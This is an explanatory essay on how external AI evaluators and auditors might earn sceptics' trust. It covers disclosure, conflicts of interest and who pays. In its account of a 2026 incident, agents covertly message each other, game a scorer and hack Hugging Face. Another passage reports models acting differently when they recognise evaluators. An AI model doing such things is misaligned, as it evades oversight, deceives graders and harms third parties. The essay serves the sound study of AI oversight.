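# Designing AI evaluators that a sceptical technical public would trust

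## Who evaluates AI systems from outside, and who doubts them?

The companies that build the most capable AI models (developers) test those models themselves and publish part of what they find. Outside organisations (evaluators) check some of that work by running their own tests on a model or reviewing the developer's claims about its safety. In the summer of 2026, some evaluators also investigated a serious incident at one of the developers. Very few other people can see what an evaluator sees, because the training data, the unreleased models and most internal records stay with the developer. The public and most engineers must therefore decide how far to trust what the evaluator reports.

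Some technically informed people decline to take it. Their reasons differ a good deal, partly because they have different kinds of work in mind.

### Four jobs

A *capability evaluation* tests what a model can do, such as finding software flaws or finishing a long programming task. METR (pronounced "meter"), an American nonprofit, has published such tests since March 2023, when it reported on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its tests up to one of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. METR did most of these in partnership with the developer, but it tested two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025 without any company involvement. If a model is public, a sceptic with enough money and skill can run a comparable test.

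A *risk assessment* is a judgement about how likely a model, or a company's practices, are to cause serious harm. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks of its own models, including the risk that AI might automate AI research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Test results alone cannot show that risk is low. Someone has to weigh them against internal data and the company's own account, and two competent people could weigh them differently. METR acknowledged this difficulty in a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had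 several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides remained uncertain about it.

An *audit of a company's practices* compares what the company does with what it has promised or what a standard requires. In the clearest example, which is still mostly a plan, six companies promised the White House in September 2026 that they would set up "robust internal controls" and bring in an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls worked (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Evaluators have already done parts of such an audit. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, and according to METR they discovered several new weaknesses. Outsiders learned something about one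 control from this, but a full audit would need an agreed standard, which the field does not yet have, as Krywko pointed out in September in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

An *incident investigation* reconstructs what AI systems did in a single event and why, and sometimes what the company did about it. An example is the investigation of the attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face in July 2026. That attack changed the whole field, and the history below covers it in more detail.

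An organisation may be very good at measuring how long a task a model can finish without being especially good at judging whether a company's managers follow their own rules. A reader who trusts the measurement need not automatically trust the judgement. Likewise, a sceptic can accept that a model is able to break into a network and still reject an evaluator's view of how much danger that creates.

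### The organisations

METR has done all four jobs, or nearly all. It began inside another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and became independent in December 2023. It once publicly denied being an auditor, which fitted its main work at the time, measuring what models could do. In October 2025 it reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports, and METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) presented risk assessment as a "new workstream", meant to produce regular assessments of whether the leading AI companies, taken together, pose a significant near-term risk of losing control of their systems. By the end of October 2026 METR had tested the internal monitoring of two developers, investigated the Hugging Face incident and placed a team inside Anthropic. In late 2025 it was asking donors for about $5 million for each main line of work; in August 2026 it announced that it had received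 commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months. METR now describes its work as evaluations, incident investigations and "other published assessments". It still avoids the word "audit", though that seems the right word for much of its work inside developers.

The other main organisations are more specialised.

- **Apollo Research** looks for signs that a model would work against human control, for instance by undermining the training or monitoring meant to keep it, or its successors, in line.
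- **Transluce**, a nonprofit laboratory led by the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, studies how models behave and builds software for analysing the records that AI agents leave.
- **Epoch AI** is a research institute that tracks trends in AI, such as computing power, and runs benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems.
- **SecureBio** works on biological threats and tests whether models could help someone cause one.
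- **The UK AI Security Institute** is a government body that tests frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of their time. It also works with METR and is one of its funders.
- **The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation** is its American counterpart, housed in the federal standards agency, NIST.

Commercial firms also do some of this work. The consultancy Accenture does evaluations for Anthropic, and the defence contractor Booz Allen tests AI systems for its clients.

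### How 2026 brought the evaluators inside

In early July 2026 OpenAI was running its models through ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an AI agent must exploit a given software flaw and retrieve a string of data, the "flag", as proof. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but agents stuck on impossible tasks discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13.

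Within hours the agents worked out how to compute the flags directly. They wrongly believed that the automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had got the flag by a forbidden method. So they organised large joint projects to deceive the scorer, and one grew into an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models and data. About 700 agents took part. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

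OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate how its agents hacked Hugging Face. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices between late July and mid-August, with about 1,300 transcripts to read. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that they published 91 pages on August 26, alongside OpenAI's own 37-page report. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which METR valued at roughly $400,000.

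The outsiders' scope was narrow. OpenAI chose the dates and excluded earlier incidents from training, as well as its own handling of the affair, which is a large omission. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several chances to spot the activity, the earliest in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using a message board. The outsiders produced a detailed account of what the agents did, but nobody had asked them to audit whether the company had managed its agents competently.

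The incident also exposed a weakness in the usual way of testing, in which evaluators often received a finished model shortly before its release. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that mainly drove the attack was a research prototype for internal use that the company never intended to release, so a test just before release could not have caught it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) concluded that outsiders need to work inside the developer, with access like an employee's, while the models are still in training.

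By then Anthropic's chief executive had proposed the same thing. On September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities because AI was speeding up its own development, and because a group of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable could do catastrophic damage. His first step was to let in "embedded evaluators", who would check that a company kept its safety commitments and report incidents. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge the same day.

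The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29 promises external auditors, but it is voluntary. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Nvidia. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". He also told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

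The first programmes followed quickly. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access, and that SecureBio and Accenture were also at work. On November 16 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four partners: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. In these time-limited pilots, Apollo planned to send six people for four months, and Transluce agreed to six weeks. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), several safety researchers said the terms fell well short of Altman's promise.

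In early December the White House added dates to the accord, requiring the six companies to hire their external auditors by December 31. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, noted that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

### Three kinds of sceptic

A long-standing suspicion about examiners is capture, in which they gradually come to serve the people they examine. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that he expects this to happen to embedded evaluators as they get a badge and a desk, go to the Friday drinks, and find that the staff "become almost your friends". Lilian Edwards, a professor emerita of law, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Some of these sceptics object to the whole scheme. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf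 (2026) asked whether the AI industry should regulate itself at all, and observed that the company proposing to slow the race was currently leading it.

Capture does not require bribery. In its Hugging Face report, METR wrote that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that a bad experience might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. It said these considerations affected judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though it stood by its substantive conclusions. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but such influence is exactly what someone worried about capture would expect to find.

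A second group fears nearly the opposite, that the evaluators belong to a movement that already believes AI may end in catastrophe, and that they read ambiguous evidence accordingly. The movement is usually effective altruism, which tries to work out how to do the most good and has made AI risk one of its main causes. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that critics had singled out individuals at METR for their ties to it. Such critics can point to METR's mission statement, where it warns that humanity could lose control of AI systems more capable than people. This belief doesn't prove bias, since people who think a danger is real are the most likely to study it, but it gives critics a reason to ask who else looked at the evidence. One former adviser to Trump wanted John Carmack, a programmer famous for work outside AI safety, to step in.

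The third sceptic may think the evaluators are honest but doubt that their measurements mean much. Eric Syphard, who runs AI work at Booz Allen, complained to Curi that many evaluations look only at performance and leave out, for example, how much a model's answers vary from one prompt to another.

Evaluators face a harder problem when models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. In August 2026 researchers at Transluce, an evaluator, found this by giving models the same tasks while varying the apparent user. The effects were small on average, but with employees of AI companies the answers tended to be more cautious and the reasoning longer and more critical. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person, but Steinhardt told Krywko that this is no longer visible in newer models. A good result may therefore describe how a model treats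 people who look like evaluators, and Steinhardt said "we don't really know how to solve it as a field". Chiodo would sample the model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt is unconvinced, because such sampling does not reveal new problems before they happen.

One person can hold more than one of these doubts, as Chiodo does. But the doubts call for different remedies, and those remedies conflict. The clearest example is embedding evaluators inside the company. People who distrust tests of finished models should welcome this, because embedded evaluators can watch training and read raw transcripts, but people worried about capture object to evaluators working inside the company at all.

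Staffing is nearly as awkward, because the people best placed to notice a badly built test have often worked at a developer. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit. Barring former employees would reassure sceptics who suspect capture, and barring effective altruists would reassure those who suspect ideology. An evaluator that did both might have trouble finding enough people to satisfy sceptics who doubt its technical competence. A large commercial auditor with no connection to the safety movement avoids the charge of ideology, but the suspicion of capture returns if the developer chooses and pays it.

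Sceptics also disagree about the direction in which evaluators are likely to err. In November, for example, METR found that the risk from Anthropic's models was low but that a warning threshold may already have been crossed. A reader who suspects capture will discount the finding of low risk, one who suspects ideology will discount the warning about the threshold, and one who distrusts the measurements has reason to discount both.

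## When does an evaluator's report give a sceptic reason to change their mind?

Sceptics may misjudge whether an evaluator deserves their trust, in either direction. In a 2009 lecture, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill complained that public debate is too often about whom people trust and seldom about who is trustworthy. Pollsters can measure trust easily. One British poll in 2007 found that 90% of respondents generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, while only 18% trusted journalists. But nobody can use this result to decide whether to believe a particular doctor. That is much harder to work out, because untrustworthy people have to hide that they are untrustworthy.

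People can misplace trust or wrongly refuse it. Investors gave billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, while some parents refused the MMR vaccine and risked measles for their own and other people's children. In the TEDx talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill therefore argued that the aim should be "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust", rather than simply more trust. By that standard, an evaluator whose reports were unreliable would have failed even if it persuaded every engineer.

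To place trust well, people need evidence of honesty, competence and reliability in a form they can assess. O'Neill thought that audits often fail to provide this. Institutions had spent twenty or thirty years building increasingly elaborate accountability systems, while polls showed trust falling, perhaps partly because outsiders could not use the paperwork. A technical public can handle a 91-page report better than most people, but it still cannot see the records behind the report. In another lecture, on a University of Cambridge website, O'Neill adds that people who have proof do not need trust. An engineer who can rerun a test has something close to proof, but has to judge the evaluator for everything else.

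### How far a report should move someone

Suppose an evaluator reports that a model is below some danger threshold. The weight of that report as evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is the chance that the evaluator would report this if the model is below the threshold, divided by the chance of the same report if the model is above it. If the ratio is 1, the report carries no information, because the evaluator was equally likely to make it either way.

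Suppose, for illustration, that a reader thinks a model is 20% likely to be above the threshold. A careful evaluator reports "below" for 95% of models that are below the threshold and 30% of models that are above it, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 3.2. Out of 100 such models, 80 are below the threshold, and the evaluator clears 76 of them. The other 20 are above it, and the evaluator wrongly clears 6. So 6 of the 82 cleared models are above the threshold, and a report of "below" should lower the reader's estimate from 20% to about 7%.

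A captured evaluator that clears 90% of dangerous models could publish the same report, word for word. It would clear the same 76 safe models but 18 dangerous ones, so the reader's estimate that a cleared model is dangerous would fall only to about 19%.

Selective publication makes a report less informative even when every test is run honestly. If the careful evaluator tests twice and publishes only a favourable result, a dangerous model has two chances to pass. If the tests err independently, at least one of them will clear it 51% of the time (1 − 0.7 × 0.7). Safe models nearly always get a favourable result. The reader's estimate that the model is dangerous therefore falls to about 11%, and with five attempts it would fall only to 17%. If the evaluator had promised to publish both tests and both results were "below", the estimate would have fallen to about 2%.

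A developer could get the same effect by hiring several evaluators and publishing only the most favourable report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends standard terms of engagement partly to prevent companies from shopping for favourable auditors.

A report can be useful to sceptics even though they often start from a different estimate of the danger. Milgrom (1981) proved in *Good News and Bad News* that one piece of evidence is better news than another, whatever the reader's starting opinion, exactly when the likelihood ratios favour it. The careful evaluator's report would lower a reader's estimate from 60% to about 32%. That reader would still be more worried than the one at 7%, but both would have lowered their estimates.

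Disagreement about the evaluator is harder to resolve, because the sceptic may not accept the 30%. Someone who thinks the evaluator is equally likely to be careful or captured should average the two error rates, which gives 60%, and will end up at about 14%. To persuade this sceptic further, the evaluator has to supply evidence about its own mistakes. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), a proposed protocol for auditing AI agents, asks auditors whose performance has been measured to report both their detection floor (roughly, the smallest share of real problems they should catch) and their rate of false flags. An auditor who reported only the detection floor could make it perfect by flagging everything. These rates are hard to measure for rare and serious dangers.

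The ratio can also fall below 1, in which case a reassuring report should make the reader more worried. *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce, 2013) studies cases in which negative information about a candidate strengthens a voter's good opinion. It shows how this can arise in a model of rational choice, although many people treat it as a sign of irrational "motivated reasoning". Something similar could happen with AI. Suppose a reader believes that developers commission reassuring reports mainly when they have something to hide, so that such a report appears for 60% of dangerous models and 30% of safe ones. If the reader initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, seeing the report should raise that to 33%. Someone who shares the reader's suspicion can't call that a mistake in reasoning. The suspicion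 may be wrong, but an evaluator would have to address it first.

### When talk is cheap

So far the error rates have been taken as given, but economists have also studied what happens when the person reporting chooses their words with the reader's reaction in mind. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows the truth and a receiver who does not. The sender would like the receiver to do something slightly different from what the truth warrants. Messages take no effort to send and the receiver cannot check them, so economists call them *cheap talk*. In the model, the sender in effect reveals only which broad range the truth lies in.

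In a standard example, a system's danger score is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. The reader wants an accurate estimate, and the evaluator wants the reader's estimate to be ten points too low. The evaluator cannot credibly report exact scores, because if readers believed them, the evaluator would subtract ten points, and readers would learn to add them back. The most informative credible reporting system has just two messages, "below 70" and "above 70". Readers who hear "below 70" guess 35, and those who hear "above 70" guess 85. An evaluator who sees a score of exactly 70 would like readers to guess 60, which is 25 points from either guess, so the evaluator gains nothing by lying. With a bias of 25 points or more, readers can learn nothing from the evaluator's messages.

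According to the lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, full honesty is possible if sender and receiver want the same thing, but messages are worthless if one side's gain is exactly the other's loss.

This fits an AI evaluator's judgement, such as "the risk is low", fairly well when much of the evidence is redacted, but it fits a measured score on a public model badly because outsiders can check the score. A false assurance could also damage an evaluator's reputation. That only restrains evaluators if somebody is likely to catch the error, and a wrong judgement about a rare catastrophe might go unnoticed for years.

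METR has admitted that its relationships with companies affected judgement calls in drafting, which suggests a modest bias, well short of outright opposition to the reader's interests. If so, under the model, a reader can learn something from METR's choice between "low" and "high" but should not put much weight on its choice between "low" and "very low". Vague wording does not prove bias, because an unbiased evaluator with poor evidence would also use broad bands.

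### What silence means, and what a veto does to it

The result is much more hopeful when the sender can stay silent but cannot lie. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of boxes that each hold between zero and 100 apples. The seller may leave a box blank or print a claim such as "at least six apples", but any claim must be true. A buyer who sees "at least six" should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have printed "at least seven". A buyer who sees a blank box should conclude that it is empty. Sellers foresee this and print the exact number. Economists say that silence *unravels*, because everyone with anything good to report reports it, leaving only the worst with a reason to stay silent.

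Milgrom reached the same conclusion in a model of a salesman who holds several pieces of data and can conceal any of them but can't misreport them. The buyer's best response is "extreme skepticism", which is to assume that whatever the salesman withholds is bad. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few items. In that case the salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer should assume that each missing item is no better than the worst one reported. It makes sense to read a short list of test results this way when the developer probably ran many more tests.

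Voluntary disclosure would make rules about publication unnecessary only under several conditions, and nearly all of them are hard to meet in AI. If they held, developers with good evaluations would release them, and readers would assume the worst about the rest.

Readers have to be able to check what they are told. Grossman's counterexample is a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is easy to make and very hard to verify. A judgement that a company's safeguards are adequate looks more like that claim than like a count of apples.

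Disclosure must also do the laboratory no harm, and for AI it often does. A full report could reveal a trade secret or a software flaw that nobody has yet fixed. It could also help a competitor, as *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) shows in a formal model. When a laboratory warns the public of a danger it has verified, defenders reduce the risk, but a rival may infer that the laboratory has made progress and speed up. A laboratory with a valuable lead loses more from this than one further behind, so in the model advanced laboratories withhold warnings more often, even though they too would suffer in an accident. The result is theoretical, and Ding grants that public records cannot show whether any actual warning changed a rival's schedule. Still, competition gives laboratories a reason for silence other than a wish to deceive, and that reason is strongest for the laboratories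 whose models matter most.

Readers must also know that there is something to disclose. Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, studied investors who cannot tell whether a company's managers are hiding information or have none. Managers hiding bad news can then pass for managers who have no news. Kwon noted that if investors learn bad news from elsewhere and the managers promptly produce information showing that things are not quite so bad, the managers probably had that information all along. The same test would work on a developer that responded to an incident by releasing an old, unpublished evaluation.

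A developer's veto over publication has a close parallel in credit rating. In 2003 Standard & Poor's began rating how well American companies were governed. *The Ownership of Ratings* (Faure-Grimaud, Peyrache and Quesada, 2007) reports that a company could see its rating before deciding whether to publish it. Most chose not to, and S&P promised not to reveal that a company had asked for a rating. The paper finds that clients can get away with hiding ratings only if both they are unsure of their own quality when they hire the rater and outsiders cannot see the hiring. A developer with a new model is usually unsure of its quality, since it wants the test partly to learn what the model can do, but whether outsiders can see the hiring is a matter of choice.

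Suppose the developer blocks every unfavourable report by the careful evaluator from the earlier example. If the evaluator ran only one test, a published "below" still lowers the reader's estimate from 20% to 7%, because the veto doesn't affect favourable results. But the veto changes what the reader can infer when no report appears, because the developer may have blocked an unfavourable one.

| What the reader knows | Chance of silence if the model is above | Chance of silence if it is below | Estimate after silence |
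|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluation took place | 70% | 5% | 78% |
| An evaluation took place, and the developer also withholds 40% of favourable reports for harmless reasons | 82% | 43% | 32% |
| Half of all models get an evaluation, but nobody says which | 85% | 53% | 29% |
| One model in ten gets an evaluation, but nobody says which | 97% | 91% | 21% |

A veto over an evaluator's report achieves very little when everyone knows that the evaluation took place, because readers can infer from the silence exactly what they would have learned from the report. The veto works when nobody knows about the evaluation, since readers then learn almost nothing from the silence. There may also have been no evaluator, because developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out.

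So it would help a good deal if evaluators announced each evaluation before anyone knew the result. A later announcement would be worth less, since the developer could allow it only when the news was good. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) sets out options for publication, from no information, through a bare statement that a review occurred, to a detailed report. Even the bare statement would move a reader from the bottom of the table towards the top. The paper also calls for evaluators to say whether any redactions are material to the conclusions, which would help readers tell harmless gaps from important ones.

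The market may not produce such announcements by itself. In *Fear of Rejection?*, Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2013) explain that product certifiers often keep failed applicants secret because sellers want to avoid the stigma and because secrecy can increase the certifier's own market power. Competition between raters doesn't necessarily help either. In a model by Faure-Grimaud and colleagues, it reduces the information that reaches the public.

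Finally, readers have to draw the right conclusion from missing information, and many don't. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports experiments in which people with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. Many recipients were not suspicious enough when information was withheld, unless they got repeated feedback. Readers of AI evaluations get very little such feedback. Committed sceptics may instead assume that every gap hides a disaster, but the 32% in the table suggests that this would be too strong.

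### Reports against interest

A biased evaluator can still be worth reading. In *The Value of Biased Information* (1985), the political scientist Randall Calvert modelled a rational decision-maker who relies on imperfect advice. Advice is useful only if it might change the decision. When an adviser who always favours a plan endorses it, the decision-maker learns little, but if that adviser opposes it, something must be badly wrong. Myers applied the idea to foreign policy in *When biased advice is a good thing* (1998) and argued that such a surprise can alert a leader to dangers in a way that a neutral adviser's warning cannot.

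Voters seem to reason like this. In *Media Bias and Influence*, Knight and Chiang found that newspaper endorsements sway readers, but that readers discount endorsements from papers that were always likely to back the candidate.

The careful evaluator in the running example says "above" for 70% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones, so its warning raises the reader's probability that a model is dangerous from 20% to 78%. The captured evaluator warns about only 10% of dangerous models. If it also warns about only 0.5% of safe models, its warning raises that probability to 83%, slightly more than the careful evaluator's does. But if it still warns about 5% of safe models, its warning raises the probability only to 33%. A reluctant evaluator's warning is therefore stronger evidence than a careful one's only if its bias reduces false alarms by a larger factor than true ones. Either way, the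 captured evaluator fails to warn about 90% of dangerous models, so nobody should choose it for the strength of its rare warnings.

The same reasoning applies to METR's mixed verdict on Anthropic. A sceptic who suspects METR is too close to Anthropic should take its warning about the threshold more seriously for that reason. Someone who thinks METR's ideology makes it alarmist should instead find its "low" rating unusually reassuring. If an alarmist evaluator rated 60% of safe models and only 5% of dangerous ones as below the threshold, that rating would cut a reader's estimate of the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to 2%.

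A report against interest is persuasive only if people agree on what the reporter's interest is, and in AI they don't. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and it restricted access to the model. A company admitting that its product is dangerous would normally count as a report against interest. But Ding recounts that OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing", since a warning about what a model can do also advertises what it can do. An evaluator's finding that a model has crossed a threshold might help the developer's sales for the same reason. If a sceptic attributes every reassurance to capture and every warning to marketing, they give both a likelihood ratio close to 1. Nothing the evaluator concludes about a model could then change their mind, though evidence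 about how the evaluator works still might.

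## Does it matter who pays the evaluator?

In financial accounting, and in much environmental and product certification, the organisation being audited chooses and pays its auditor. This arrangement, called *auditee pays*, creates a conflict of interest because an auditor who reports bad news may lose the client. Outsiders struggle to tell how often the conflict corrupts a report, but a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat measured it.

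### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid a private firm, whose staff measured its pollution three times a year and reported to the state regulator. The scheme had safeguards that would seem reasonable in a proposal for auditing AI companies. Auditors needed technical qualifications and recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify anyone who filed a false report.

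The scheme still worked badly. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that it produced unreliable information. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that would typically have cost about 40,000 to do properly, so auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

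The researchers worked with the regulator to change the rules for 233 of the 473 eligible plants around two cities, chosen at random, during 2009 and 2010. The other 240 carried on as before. Under the new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced second measurements, or *back-checks*, of a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
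- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year the colleges also back-checked plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors, which allowed a direct comparison.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | about 5% |
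| Particulate readings that auditors placed just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings that back-checks placed just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

For particulates, auditors under the old rules reported 7% of plants as over the limit, when the true figure was 59%. The new rules greatly reduced false reporting but did not end it.

Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants under the new rules. The improvement therefore did not come from finding more honest auditors. This matters for arguments about AI evaluators, which often focus on the character of particular people.

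The plants also polluted less under the new rules. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The estimated reduction is partly due to a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. It falls to 0.11 standard deviations when the top 1% of readings are capped, although the researchers give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

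The trial cannot show which of the changes caused the improvement, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Two comparisons are suggestive, though neither was randomised. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, and auditors seem to have reported more accurately at plants under the old rules after a recent back-check. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on each other. If plants can still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even when the pay comes from a pool. Random assignment doesn't help much if the fee is too low to cover the measurements.

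So the Gujarat trial does not prove that someone other than the plants must pay for audits. In a separate report on the trial, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) recommended that a permanent scheme charge the plants themselves, though the plants could no longer pick the auditor or bargain over the fee. Proper audits would cost roughly $400 more per plant each year, and back-checks another $180. According to a later summary by Duflo and colleagues, the state government officially adopted the reforms in January 2015.

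Duflo and colleagues ran a second experiment, in which the regulator raised its own inspections of randomly chosen plants from 1.4 to 3.1 a year. It cited more plants for violations but imposed hardly any more of the costly penalties that would have made inspection a credible threat. In the preliminary results, pollution did not fall significantly.

There are two reasons to be cautious about applying this to AI. An engineer can measure the same chimney again ten days later to find out roughly what the auditor should have reported, but nobody can check a judgement that catastrophic risk is low this way. The trial also left out the largest plants, so the researchers had no data on those plants' auditors, which were mostly nonprofit institutions such as engineering colleges. These auditors are the closest parallel to a nonprofit like METR, and the researchers speculated that they cared more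 about their reputations and had less reason to distort results.

### When the product is a judgement

A bond rating is more like an AI risk assessment than a smoke reading is, because it is a judgement about whether a borrower will repay. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, while Standard & Poor's went on charging investors until July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) used this gap to compare both agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

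While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, such as those likely to bring in higher fees. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, enough to save an issuer around $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. This distortion is much milder than the one in Gujarat and would be very hard to spot in any single rating.

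The higher ratings may also have been better. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies paid by issuers became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting default. One possible explanation is that companies told more to agencies they were paying. If so, AI evaluators face the same trade-off, since a developer may be more willing to open its records to an evaluator it is paying.

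Having users pay for a rating does not make the rater neutral either. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes research in which ratings favoured the paying investor's position. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors. This is mildly encouraging for AI, where the most sceptical readers are often technically skilled.

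### Who pays for AI evaluation now

Developers pay for most evaluations of their models because they run most of them themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) examines 75 public system cards, the documents in which developers report a model's tests and safeguards, and traces each evaluation cited to the organisation that ran it and that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations internally. The same few outside evaluators appear in different developers' cards, and some receive funding from developers whose models they help to evaluate. A small group of foundations, companies and governments supplies the rest of the visible funding, which is significantly more concentrated than chance would predict.

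The map covers only what evaluators and funders disclose, so it omits undisclosed payments and any evaluations that a developer chose to leave out of its card. A simple count also gives a brief test the same weight as a month of investigation. The 68% is best read as describing what developers publish, and it does not measure how much outsiders influence decisions.

The main evaluators are funded in quite different ways. METR states in a fundraising appeal that it has never taken payment from a leading developer for running an evaluation. It accepts donations from developers' employees, but not from senior decision-makers, and keeps such gifts below half of its funding. Developers give METR free access to their models, in several cases for research unrelated to any particular evaluation, and METR has also accepted computing credits.

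METR is probably tied to the companies by its need for access to their models, not by the cash value of this help. The free use of OpenAI's models during the Hugging Face investigation was worth less than 1% of what donors committed to METR in the six months to August 2026. METR could pay for that use itself, but it could not buy access to an unreleased model elsewhere. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter essay, similarly concludes that METR has dealt with its dependence on developers' money but not on their permission.

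Apollo Research sells products as well as doing evaluations. Sales could free it from relying on donors, but they create a new problem if the buyers are developers, or companies that want to stay on good terms with developers. Transluce is a nonprofit, like METR and Epoch AI, so no owner takes a profit, but a sceptic would still need to know who funds it and who could withdraw that funding.

Epoch AI's page *Funders* lists every donation of $70,000 or more, nearly always with the amount. The disclosed amounts since 2022 total about $50 million. Roughly $48 million of that, or 96%, came from Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy and funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. One grant in October 2026 was worth $22.7 million. Epoch also earns money from contracts, including some with the companies whose models it tests, and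 one of those contracts caused the field's best-known funding scandal.

### FrontierMath

In November 2024 Epoch released FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Nearly all the problems were secret, so that developers could not train models on them. On December 20 OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored just over 25%. Earlier models had scored less than 2%. In a revised version of its paper, dated the same day, Epoch thanked OpenAI for its support in creating the benchmark.

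In January 2025 one of Epoch's contractors complained on the web forum LessWrong that mathematicians who had written the problems had not known about OpenAI's funding. Fortune (2025) reported that Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and explained that OpenAI's contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier.

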